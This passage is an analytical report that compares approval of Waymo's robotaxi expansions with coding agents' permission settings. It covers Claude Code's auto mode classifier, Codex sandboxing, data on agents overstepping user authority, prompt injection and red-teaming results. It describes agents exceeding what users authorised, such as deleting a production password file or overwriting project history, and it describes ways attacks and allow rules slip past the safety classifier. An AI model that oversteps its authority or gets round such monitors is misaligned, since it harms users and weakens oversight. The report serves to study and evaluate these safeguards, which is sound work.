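San Francisco had gone further in 2023 and asked for a rehearing of Waymo's original permit. SFMTA, the city's transportation agency, objected that the permit set no limits on area, hours or fleet size and did not require Waymo to report how often its cars interfered with traffic. It also argued that the advice letter process was too informal to produce an adequate record of evidence.

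Waymo (2026) replied to the San Diego protests that the commission had already considered and rejected local control. When San Francisco proposed that companies test only in collaboration with local authorities, the commission refused because this would create a "patchwork of local regulations" and give cities a veto over the service. Waymo added that no other local agency in the new territory had opposed its filing.

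The patchwork argument is convincing against a city veto, because a ride from Berkeley to San José crosses several cities and any one of them could block it. The argument is much less convincing against narrower powers, such as requiring a company to agree with the transit agency on a plan for keeping stalled cars off the tracks. A statewide rule could give every city that power on the same terms.

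The DMV's new rules give cities a slightly larger role. A company that applies for a wider domain must certify that it has sent local authorities the list of roads it will use, its hours and its start date. Local emergency officials can also declare a temporary avoidance area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or stay away. This power could be valuable during a fire, but it gives a city no say over ordinary service.

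### What approval adds to the company's own review

One benefit is disclosure. The CPUC publishes Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), so anyone can check where and in what conditions the company is allowed to drive. The public can also read the safety plan, the protests and the staff's reasons for dismissing them. Under the DMV's new rules, companies must report their miles and any stranded vehicles every quarter, so the department will be able to compare a company's promises with its service after an expansion.

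How much a company must disclose depends on the kind of permit it holds. Tesla's Bay Area service has a human in the driver's seat and, according to Electrek, operates under the same kind of permit as a limousine company. It therefore does not have to submit the quarterly safety filings that the CPUC requires of Waymo and Zoox.

The power to withdraw approval is probably more useful than the approval itself. The California DMV can restrict a permit until the company shows how it fixed the problem, and requesting a hearing does not pause an order that takes immediate effect. California used its power over an approved domain in November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. A company's internal board cannot provide this safeguard, because its members have an interest in keeping the service open. However, the regulator can act only after something has gone wrong, and only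 if it finds out.

### Other jurisdictions

Arizona and Texas require much less before a company enters a new city. A 2021 Arizona law requires a company that wants to run driverless cars to submit a plan for dealing with the police and a written statement that the cars can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition. Texas had no comparable permit until a 2025 law required companies to get the state's authorisation for commercial driverless service. Applicants certify that their vehicles meet the requirements, as in Arizona, and the state can suspend or restrict the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. Texas also bars its cities from regulating automated driving. Neither state reviews expansions to new cities as California does, so when Waymo entered Dallas, the main check was its own readiness review.

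Federal regulators mostly deal with the vehicle rather than where it drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets design standards and oversees recalls. For nearly a decade, it has also invited companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments. Covington notes that the agency neither approves nor comments on them.

Zoox also needed a federal exemption because its purpose-built robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, and the federal standards assume that a car has a human driver. NHTSA granted a commercial exemption, and Zoox began paid rides in Las Vegas in August 2026, the Los Angeles Times reports. The exemption does not replace state permission. California accepts one as part of an application for a car without manual controls, but the company still has to satisfy the DMV about the car's operating domain.

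NHTSA's other main power, the recall, applies after launch. FOX Business' *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, which covered the August approval, reported that the agency had found a software fault that could let cars enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at the posted speed. Through a recall, NHTSA can make a company fix such a fault wherever its cars operate, which no single state can do.

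Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides powers differently. The national government authorises a vehicle to drive itself in specified locations and circumstances, under safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A separate permit covers passenger services, and the government can grant one for a taxi-like service only with the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. In London, that authority is Transport for London, which could therefore veto Waymo's planned service there, whereas California refused to create a local veto of this kind. In 2025, the government said it aimed to open the permit scheme in spring 2026 and put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

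The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) works through type approval, in which one country's authority checks a vehicle type and other participating countries accept the result. Its members planned a June 2026 vote on a regulation for automated driving systems, based on a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring of vehicles in service. Approval under this regulation could spare a company from proving the same technology again in each country. Permission to run a taxi service in a particular city would remain a separate local matter.

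## How settings widen what an AI agent can do

A developer can widen a coding agent's operating envelope by editing a line in a file or pressing two keys, often without anyone else's approval. Two such agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can edit files and run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The table draws on Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, from June.

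| Setting | Who can change it | What the product checks | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting a tool or data source | A user, in a configuration file or at launch | Codex asks before any call that the tool itself labels destructive | The configuration entry |
| Granting a credential | Whoever controls the account | Later actions, but seldom the grant itself | The account system's log, if it keeps one |
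| Saving an allow rule | A user, or an administrator for everyone | Claude Code suspends very broad rules in auto mode | A line in a settings file |
| Changing the permission mode | A user, within an administrator's limits | Claude Code warns before the first use of its least restricted mode | The saved default, if any; Codex can log the policy for each session |
| Opening network access | A user, within an administrator's limits | Codex can compare addresses with a list | A line in a configuration file |
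| Scheduling unattended runs | Whoever can start the program from a script | Claude Code denies calls that need approval, unless a rule or program grants it | The script and the session transcript |
| Letting an agent start other agents | The agent, where its settings permit | Claude Code's auto mode reviews the task, the actions and the final report | The transcript, and a warning on a flagged report |

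The agent could also try to change these settings, since many are in ordinary files. Claude Code protects its configuration files, and allow rules cannot override that protection, but in its least restricted mode the agent can write to these files without asking. Codex makes its configuration folder in the workspace read-only by default.

The records show what changed better than they show why, because a settings file contains the new value and nobody has to write down a reason. Codex can log the model and approval policy at the start of each session, and whether a user or a setting approved each tool call, but OpenAI leaves this logging off by default. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions for the user, but a list of the actions that went ahead would be more useful for tracing an expansion.

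### Permission modes and allow rules

Claude Code has six permission modes. In Manual mode, it asks before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. A second mode lets it edit and delete files in the working folder without asking, and a third lets it explore and propose a plan but not edit. In auto mode, another AI model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. In "don't ask" mode, Claude Code refuses any action that would normally need the user's approval, and in bypass mode it runs almost everything without asking.

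Codex's sandbox mode limits what a command can reach, and the operating system enforces that limit. A separate approval policy determines when Codex has to ask for permission. A user can therefore turn off every approval prompt and still confine the agent to one folder. Turning off the sandbox as well is a much larger step because it removes that confinement.

Users can switch modes easily. In Claude Code, Shift+Tab cycles through them, and switching to auto mode needs no confirmation. When Claude Code asks about a shell command, it can also offer to approve the command and switch to auto mode together, so a person who meant to answer only one question can change how the product handles all later ones. Bypass mode is harder to reach because the user has to enable it when starting the session. A project's own settings files cannot turn on either mode, which prevents a downloaded project from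 widening the agent's envelope in this way. Administrators can disable both modes. OpenAI restricts its own use of Codex to sandboxed modes.

An allow rule lets a class of actions through without a prompt. In auto mode, Claude Code checks saved rules first, then approves most reading and most edits in the working folder, and sends most of what remains to the classifier. An action that matches an allow rule therefore skips the classifier, with a few exceptions.

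This is why Claude Code suspends the broadest rules in auto mode, such as one that allows every command starting with "python". A Python program can do almost anything the user's account can do. Narrow rules, such as one for running a project's tests, stay in force. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that many users save broad rules for convenience while approving actions by hand, and acknowledges that any list of dangerous rules will be incomplete. Codex's automatic reviewer has a similar gap, since it assesses only actions that already need approval, so allowing more in advance leaves it less to check.

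Permissions can also outlast their purpose. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes "lingering authority", where a permission granted for one subtask remains valid after the subtask ends. An allow rule that someone saved for an afternoon's work can likewise stay in effect after the work is done.

### Networks, unattended runs and other agents

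Codex runs commands without network access by default, and one line of configuration turns it on. Commands can then reach any address unless the user also enables a separate filter, which someone in a hurry may not do. For its own staff, OpenAI permits expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Claude Code can open the network more narrowly. The agent lists the addresses a sandboxed command needs, and approval of that list applies only to that command.

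Claude Code normally starts unattended runs in Manual mode and, because nobody is there to answer a prompt, denies any call that still needs approval. This is cautious, but when a job fails, it gives whoever wrote the script a reason to add allow rules or choose auto mode.

Auto mode also gives people fewer chances to step in when a run is unattended. In an interactive session, Claude Code asks before it first reads a file outside the working folder, while an unattended run reads the file without asking. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user. An unattended run normally has nobody to ask, so it skips the blocked action and keeps working. Repeated blocks that would have alerted a user may then go unread in a log.

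An agent can also hand part of its task to another agent, called a subagent. The subagent receives the first agent's instruction in place of a user's message, so every task looks as if the user authorised it. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, each action under the usual rules, and the whole job at the end. If the final review finds a problem, any harmful action has already happened, but Claude Code attaches a warning to the subagent's report before delivering it.

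### From a new credential to the first command

Suppose the coding agent from the production database example is Claude Code in auto mode, and it changes the database by running the company's script, `./migrate.sh`. The script reads the database's address and password from a file. An engineer uses a text editor to replace the test copy's details in that file with those of the production database. Nothing would prompt Claude Code to review an edit that a person makes outside it.

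The engineer then asks the agent to remove duplicate orders, and the agent prepares the change and runs `./migrate.sh`. If the engineer saved an allow rule for that command while working on the test copy, where the rule was harmless, it still applies because it matches the text of the command, which hasn't changed. The command then runs on the real orders immediately, without going to the classifier.

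Without the rule, the command goes to the classifier, which blocks production migrations by default, but only if it recognises them. It receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's instruction file. Anthropic withholds the contents of files the agent has read, to keep hostile text from influencing the decision. If the new address appears only in the password file, the classifier may be unable to distinguish production from the test copy. In Manual mode, the engineer would see a prompt for the same command as the day before, and Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of prompts.

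The outcome in Codex would depend on where it runs. Its cloud version removes stored secrets before the agent starts work, so the agent couldn't use a password stored that way. On the engineer's own computer, Codex would ask before connecting to a remote database, unless the engineer had already allowed network access for the test copy. Even then, a list of permitted addresses could block the production server.

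*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a valid credential does not show that a particular action is authorised, and that a system should decide this at each tool call. Someone who gives an agent a database password may want it to add one column to a table, but the password also lets it delete the table. If it did, the transcript would contain the command, but a line in a password file would have made the deletion possible, and teams usually keep such files out of version control. Anthropic's internal incident log includes attempted migrations against a production database, so this kind of mistake does happen.

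### Why one new tool changes more than one thing

A set of *n* tools contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more, one with each existing tool. Most new pairs are harmless. For example, a calculator is unlikely to make a calendar dangerous. But a reviewer has to consider all ten new pairs to find the exceptions, and reviewing the new tool alone covers none of them. New tools are also easy to find. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents.

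Chu (2026) notes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that individually authorised actions can cause harm when combined. The best-known case is an agent that can read untrusted text, see private data and send messages externally.

An attacker might write an email telling the agent to send a customer list to a certain address. Hiding instructions in material an agent reads is called prompt injection. This theft requires an agent that can read untrusted text, see private data and send messages out. If the agent cannot send anything out, the attacker can still mislead it but cannot receive the list. If it sees no private data, it has nothing secret to pass on. If it reads only trusted text, the attacker cannot reach it, though the agent could still leak something by mistake. An agent with all three abilities can carry out the theft using only tools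 its owner approved.

A team may complete this combination without noticing. It might connect its customer database one month and a web browser another, each for a good reason. A browser can supply two of the abilities, because it loads pages written by strangers and can send data out inside a web address. An email account with permission to send can supply all three. Surapani and colleagues make a related point about the inbox, which is a source of both data and hostile instructions.

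Some tools let an agent obtain further tools. Stix and colleagues give the example of access to cloud accounts and credentials, which could let an AI system allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. One setting can change several behaviours at once. Full access in Codex switches web search from stored copies of pages to live results, which increases the agent's exposure to text that an attacker controls. Claude Code's auto mode removes most prompts and also nudges the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions.

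The most dependable protection is to remove one of the three abilities, such as by blocking network access while the agent works with customer records. This makes the agent less useful, and someone has to keep track of all three. Surapani and colleagues count limiting the combined effect of permitted actions among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

### Wording as a setting

An agent's instructions also affect which actions it takes, even when its tools and credentials stay the same. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often coding agents go beyond a harmless request. The researchers expanded 101 scenarios, covering 24 kinds of overreach, into 500 by generating variants. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of the production passwords. A careful agent deletes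 the rubbish and asks about the file.

Qu and colleagues placed such traps in every scenario. Before accepting a scenario, they checked that a scripted cautious agent would trigger fewer traps than a scripted overeager one. During each test, software logged the agent's shell commands and internal file operations and compared the files before and after. They then used fixed rules, not another AI model, to determine whether the agent had overstepped.

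The most striking result comes from a smaller set of 76 hand-picked scenarios. Each had two versions, identical except for a block of text stating what the user had authorised. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 overstepped in none of the scenarios with this text and in 13 (17.1%) without it. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8% when the text was removed. The text is therefore the likely cause of the difference.

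The effect was much smaller in the 500 scenarios, where the wording, files and traps also varied. Qu and colleagues report this comparison for two models running in Claude Code. Without a clear statement of scope, the rate was only about 3 percentage points higher, which could be chance. With about 165 scenarios at each level of clarity, the test could easily have missed a difference of several points. Results from the smaller set were also unstable, with one model's rate without the text at 21.1% in one round and 6.6% in another. An explicit boundary can therefore matter a good deal in some tasks, but these results don't justify expecting a 17-point improvement from adding one everywhere.

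The researchers turned off the products' permission checks, so these rates describe what the agents did when nothing stopped them. They also had people review 50 of the runs, 25 of which the rules had flagged. The reviewers agreed with 19 of those 25 flags, so some of the recorded oversteps are false alarms.

Even with these limits, deleting a sentence from an instruction file should count as a configuration change. A colleague might cut a line about what the agent may touch because it seemed obvious. Claude Code also treats a boundary typed into the conversation, such as "don't push", as a reason to block matching actions. But it doesn't save the boundary as a rule, so the boundary can be lost when Claude Code condenses the history of a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

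### Changes nobody at the deployment chose

An agent's envelope can also grow when a vendor changes a default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, auto mode began as a research preview that developers had to switch on. By November 2026, new versions of Claude Code started ordinary terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, unless a setting or an exception applied. A developer who had never chosen a mode could install an update, and the agent would stop asking for approval before most commands. Anthropic had tested auto mode, and Claude Code shows a notice the first time, but the developer's team may never have decided to use it.

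The rules of auto mode changed too. Anthropic's earlier account of the mode listed pushing code directly to a project's main branch among the blocked actions. The November documentation allows pushes to any branch of the current project, including the default one, as long as they break no other rule. Newer versions also added restrictions, such as a block on reading credentials that belong to the host computer. The classifier's default model changed from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

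Connected tools can also change, though the user's configuration may look the same as when it was approved. In this tool-set drift, a tool behaves differently under the same name, or a connected service changes which tools it offers. Chu warns that a malicious MCP server can hide instructions in its tool descriptions, and an ordinary software update could alter a description by accident. Codex always asks before calling a tool whose own label marks it as destructive. If an update removed that label, the prompt would no longer be guaranteed, though other approval settings might still trigger one.

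Rashidi connects MCP threats with an older security problem, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. With agent tools, the gap between check and use could last for months. A team could keep a copy of each tool's description and review any changes before using the tool again, but the description won't reveal every change in what the tool does.

A vendor may also replace the model while the permissions stay the same. Qu and colleagues ran three models in each of four agent products in the 500 scenarios.

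| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |

Replacing MiniMax with Sonnet more than doubled the rate of overstepping in Claude Code but made no clear difference in Codex. Sonnet had the highest rate of the three models in Claude Code and the lowest in Codex, so a test of a model in one product is poor evidence of how it will behave in another.

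OpenHands, an open-source agent that tends to ask before continuing, had the lowest rate with every model and completed slightly more of the tasks than the others. Qu and colleagues attribute its lower rates to how it controls permissions. That is plausible, but the products also differ in their built-in instructions and tools, and the comparison doesn't separate these causes. When a vendor replaces the model, a team's old test results are for a combination of product and model that it no longer runs.

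## The evidence behind a wider default in Claude Code

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it published several tests to support the change. It had released the mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 7 August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode a week later. Hall (2026) confirmed the switch in *PSA* on 14 August. Enterprise customers still had to opt in at first.

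The change reduced human oversight but gave Claude Code no new tools or credentials. The classifier that reviews commands in the user's place first makes a fast yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more slowly about whatever it flagged. A separate check looks for hostile instructions in the material Claude reads and adds a warning when it finds any.

Anthropic wanted to know whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". It says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

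### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

In the largest study, Anthropic hired 1,053 participants through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the participant approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the participant approved it.

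Participants stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Participant refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Participant approved it | 800 | 110 |

Participants caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Someone who reviews prompts as they did would therefore add very little protection to the classifier's.

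With over a thousand participants, sampling error is small, and the 95% interval for the human rate runs from about 12% to 16%. It is harder to know whether the participants behaved like ordinary users. Someone in a vendor's test environment has no customer data to lose and may approve prompts more casually than an engineer at work. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual.

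Participants blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits the idea that frequent prompts tire people, although the participants who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest workers.

The experiment tests only whether a classifier blocks the commands it should, so one that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The best published figure for how often harmless actions are wrongly blocked comes from an earlier engineering post, in which Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 0.4% of them in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by its employees' agents.

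### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. An AI model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured how severe any harm was, with deleting rows from a production database rated 7. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that a deletion the user had requested would not count against the agent.

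Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for. Anthropic found a lower rate in auto mode at every severity level it tested.

This study benefits from real users and real projects, but its percentages describe only flagged sessions. Suppose the pipeline flagged 1% of 100,000 manual sessions and 3% of 100,000 auto mode sessions. The same percentages would then mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions, making auto mode look slightly worse. These flag rates and session totals are invented, and Anthropic does not publish the real ones. The pipeline could plausibly flag the two kinds of session at different rates, for instance if it treats a blocked command as a reason for review.

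Users also chose their own mode in those months, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Someone about to change a production system might well have kept manual approval. The result is good evidence that auto mode did not cause an obvious surge of serious harm, but weaker evidence that it caused the lower rate.

Auto mode also changes how much people use the agent. Anthropic says that its users on business plans complete about 25% more pull requests (packages of proposed code changes) and that Claude can work unattended for longer. More use creates more opportunities for harm. If auto mode does cut the rate of serious harm from 6.3 to 2.4, use would have to grow to about 2.6 times its earlier level before total harm was as high as before. A 25% increase would therefore preserve most of the benefit.

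### Deliberate attacks

Apollo Research spent two weeks red-teaming auto mode, attacking it to find weaknesses. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful attacks and recommendations. Anthropic changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested it, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

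On these unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate (the share of dangerous actions the classifier let through) fell from 12% to 7%. That combined figure could overstate the improvement because it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. But if the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, these gains and losses imply that the new one missed about 8% of them, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks.

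Anthropic warns that the 7% applies only to these attacks, which are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the work as a pilot for developing its methods and gives no miss rates of its own. Apollo also develops a monitoring product for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the field but no obvious interest in a good result for Anthropic.

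A second outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection at Anthropic's request. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts against each model succeeded. This is limited evidence of how well auto mode works, because the classifier had few attacks left to block. Even with permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average.

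The test ran each of 72 attacks ten times. Runs of the same attack resemble one another, so the 720 runs are closer to 72 independent tests than to 720. The attacks had been tuned to work on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that another researcher, Rehberger, later got attacks past Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of every five runs. Rehberger cautions that these samples are too small to give a general success rate.

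### Fifty-two real actions

The engineering post also gives a less favorable result, based on 52 real cases in which Claude attempted actions that went further than its user wanted. Anthropic took these cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed 17% of them, a figure the company calls "the honest number".

Seventeen per cent of 52 is nine actions. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion, gives the limits as

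(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed share (9/52), *n* is the number of actions (52) and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result runs from about 9% to 30%.

The 52 actions are enough to show that the classifier misses a meaningful share of real oversteps and probably catches more than two-thirds of them. They are too few to show whether it does worse on real oversteps than on the planted commands, where it missed 11%, because 11% lies inside the interval. Narrowing the interval to about three percentage points either side would take around 600 actions. They are slow to collect because, for each one, Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and a person has to notice.

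The interval also accounts only for sampling error. The sample excludes oversteps that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to spot too. The engineers used this set to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should read, so 17% may be somewhat optimistic for new cases. On the other hand, Anthropic has since changed both the rules and the underlying model. The August announcement includes no updated figure for these actions.

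In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR", and Claude might then overwrite the project's history. The request sounds like permission, but it doesn't mention overwriting anything.

### Tests by outsiders, and OpenAI's figures

In an independent test of this weakness, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests about running and maintaining software in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the extent or the risk was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, and the agents often used such edits when the expected command was unavailable. Among the 160 actions the classifier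 did review, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. That seems right. Ordinary work also includes clear requests, so the 81% does not estimate how often auto mode fails in a typical office. The test also dates from April, before the changes that followed Apollo's work. Still, vague requests are common, and the study shows how much a miss rate can change with the mix of tasks.

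*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared auto mode with no approval step. On 682 tasks with a built-in danger, harm occurred in 14.8% of runs with auto mode and 19.7% without approval. On 102 tasks where the harm was hidden inside a program the user had asked the agent to run, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%, a gap that could be due to chance.

These figures come from a setup that differs from the product customers use. The agent and the classifier both ran on models from other companies, and the runs without approval used a different agent program, so approval wasn't the only difference between the runs. Wu and colleagues were also presenting a competing system. Still, the hidden-harm result is what one would expect from any reviewer that reads a command without seeing what the program it runs will do.

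Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, had raised much the same problem the day after the August announcement. He imagined a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files before running the tests, using a command that actually steals data. He could not see how any version of auto mode would stop it. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still missed 11% of the planted commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results.

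OpenAI has published comparable figures for Codex's automatic reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and approved 99.1% of real requests from OpenAI's own use. The paper illustrates the reviewer's workload with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer refused seven of the remaining 720.

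The 90.3% and Anthropic's 89% are close but not directly comparable, because they come from different cases and Codex relies on its sandbox as well as its reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that red-teamers found ways to mislead the reviewer. They report no comparison with human reviewers, so their figures cannot show whether replacing the user's approval made Codex safer or less safe.

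### An average user or a careful one

Anthropic's case depends heavily on people reviewing prompts badly. The company reports that users approve 97% of prompts, but a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were safe. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. People can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so that comparison doesn't prove carelessness either. The experiment with planted commands is much better evidence because reviewers should have refused every one of them.

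The engineering post also compares auto mode with a stricter baseline, someone who approves every action carefully. For that person, Anthropic wrote, auto mode is "arguably a regression". The August studies don't test this, because none of them includes reviewers who had time to read each command and knew that some might be dangerous. Such reviewers would presumably catch far more than 13.6%, but it is unknown whether they would catch more than 89%.

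Waymo compares its crash rates with those of ordinary human drivers and its collision avoidance with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver. Anthropic's studies have an equivalent of the first baseline but not the second. An average is also easier to justify as a baseline for cars, because pedestrians have to share the road with whoever is driving, and a fleet that crashes less than the average driver makes them safer. Harm from a coding agent falls mostly on the organisation that uses it, and that organisation may know that its engineers review production commands much more carefully than the average user does.

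This matters more because the new default also reached users who had never chosen a mode, most of whom had presumably been starting in Manual mode. Users who had chosen another default kept it, though some were asked whether to switch. The engineering post had recommended auto mode mainly for people who were already skipping permission checks. Auto mode restores some oversight for them, but it removes some for a careful user who had been in Manual mode.

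The careful group may be small, because many users had already saved broad allow rules or bypassed the checks. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. But since the default applies to every new session, users who follow this advice have to remember to leave auto mode before starting risky work.

### From Claude Code to other apps

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic added a note to its announcement saying that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Anthropic said it had tested auto mode internally and through outside red-teaming, and had used the findings to strengthen it "across all our products". It also said that the announcement's figures are specific to Claude Code.

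Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets Claude read and act on websites, also defaults to auto mode when its side panel runs as a session of Cowork, another Anthropic agent product. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that the company tested the safety check extensively and that outside security experts tried to get dangerous actions past it. Neither the guide nor the October note gives results for any app other than Claude Code, just as Waymo gives none from its local testing in new cities.

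Some of the evidence probably carries over to the extension. The Trajectory Labs scenarios included browser tasks, some of which required Claude to work from screenshots, although they ran in Claude Code with browser tools that Trajectory Labs had built. Anthropic also says that, in every mode of the extension, Claude may not make purchases or permanently delete files or messages, and needs explicit permission before it enters sensitive information into a website.

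Other parts of the evidence depend on the setting. One reason Claude Code allows edits in a project folder without review is that programmers keep earlier versions of their files and can undo a bad change, but nobody can undo an email once the recipient has read it. Users can also usually tell something about what a shell command will do by reading it, but may learn almost nothing from a click on a button marked "Submit" without seeing the page around it. The guide advises users to stay close when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

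The human baseline may also change in an office app. Participants in the August study had to recognise a dangerous command in the middle of coding work, and 86.4% of them approved it. People don't need technical knowledge to object when Claude is about to send a salary list to a client, so they might catch more mistakes in an office app than participants did in the experiment, or they might click "Allow" just as automatically.

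## What staged rollouts can and cannot detect

A company that has no test results for a new setting can release it to a small share of users and watch what happens before giving it to everyone else. For an AI agent, evidence from a staged rollout is often the easiest to get. Its quality depends mainly on how often the possible harm occurs and how soon somebody would notice it.

### Flags, canaries and controls

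Most staged rollouts rely on a feature flag, a switch that turns a function on for chosen users without releasing a new version of the software. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes flag systems that start with a few servers or users, expand to a larger group, usually 1% to 10% of users, and can reverse each change separately. Engineers call the first small group the canary.

Suppose a vendor wants its coding agent to install software packages without asking. Engineers put the new behaviour behind a flag and turn it on for a random 5% of users, the canary group. The other 95% are the control group. Before the rollout starts, the engineers choose what to measure, such as failed sessions, and how large a difference between the groups would make them stop. If the difference stays within that limit for the planned period, they widen the release to perhaps 25% of users and check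 again. Otherwise, they turn the flag off.

Google's *Canarying Releases* recommends running the canary and control groups at the same time. People use a service differently at weekends, so a team that compares Monday's results with Sunday's will confuse the effect of its change with the effect of the day. The team also has to look at the canary's figures separately. If a change makes 20% of requests fail but reaches only 5% of traffic, the overall failure rate rises by one percentage point, which can easily be mistaken for noise.

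Google recommends using perhaps no more than a dozen measures, since each needs a sensible limit. The first stage should rely on obvious signs of trouble such as crashes, and the larger stages that follow can add subtler ones. Google also strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping changes make it hard to tell which one caused a problem.

Staged rollouts suit configuration changes as well as new code. Google says that new programs and configuration changes trigger most of its incidents. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze expects canaries to prevent a quarter of its incidents, which leaves three-quarters that canaries would not prevent.

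### How many sessions a comparison needs

A canary can reveal a harm only if the harm happens during the canary. If each session has the same independent probability *p* of causing it, the chance of seeing at least one case in *n* sessions is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 20% of requests fail, a sample of 20 has a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 sessions, a canary release of 10,000 sessions has less than a 10% chance of including even one case. After full release, a million sessions would include about ten.

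Seeing one case may not settle much, because the old setting may cause the same harm at some lower rate. The team then has to compare the control group's rate, *p*₁, with the canary's, *p*₂. The approximate number of sessions needed in each group is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which is the chance of a false alarm when the two rates are equal. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference when it is real.

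Suppose a new setting doubles the rate of a harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000 sessions. The expression in square brackets is then about 0.0003 and the squared difference is 0.00000001, so each group needs about 235,000 sessions. The control group would have around 24 harmful sessions and the canary around 47. If each group has 10,000 sessions a day, the test takes about 24 days and would still miss the doubling one time in five.

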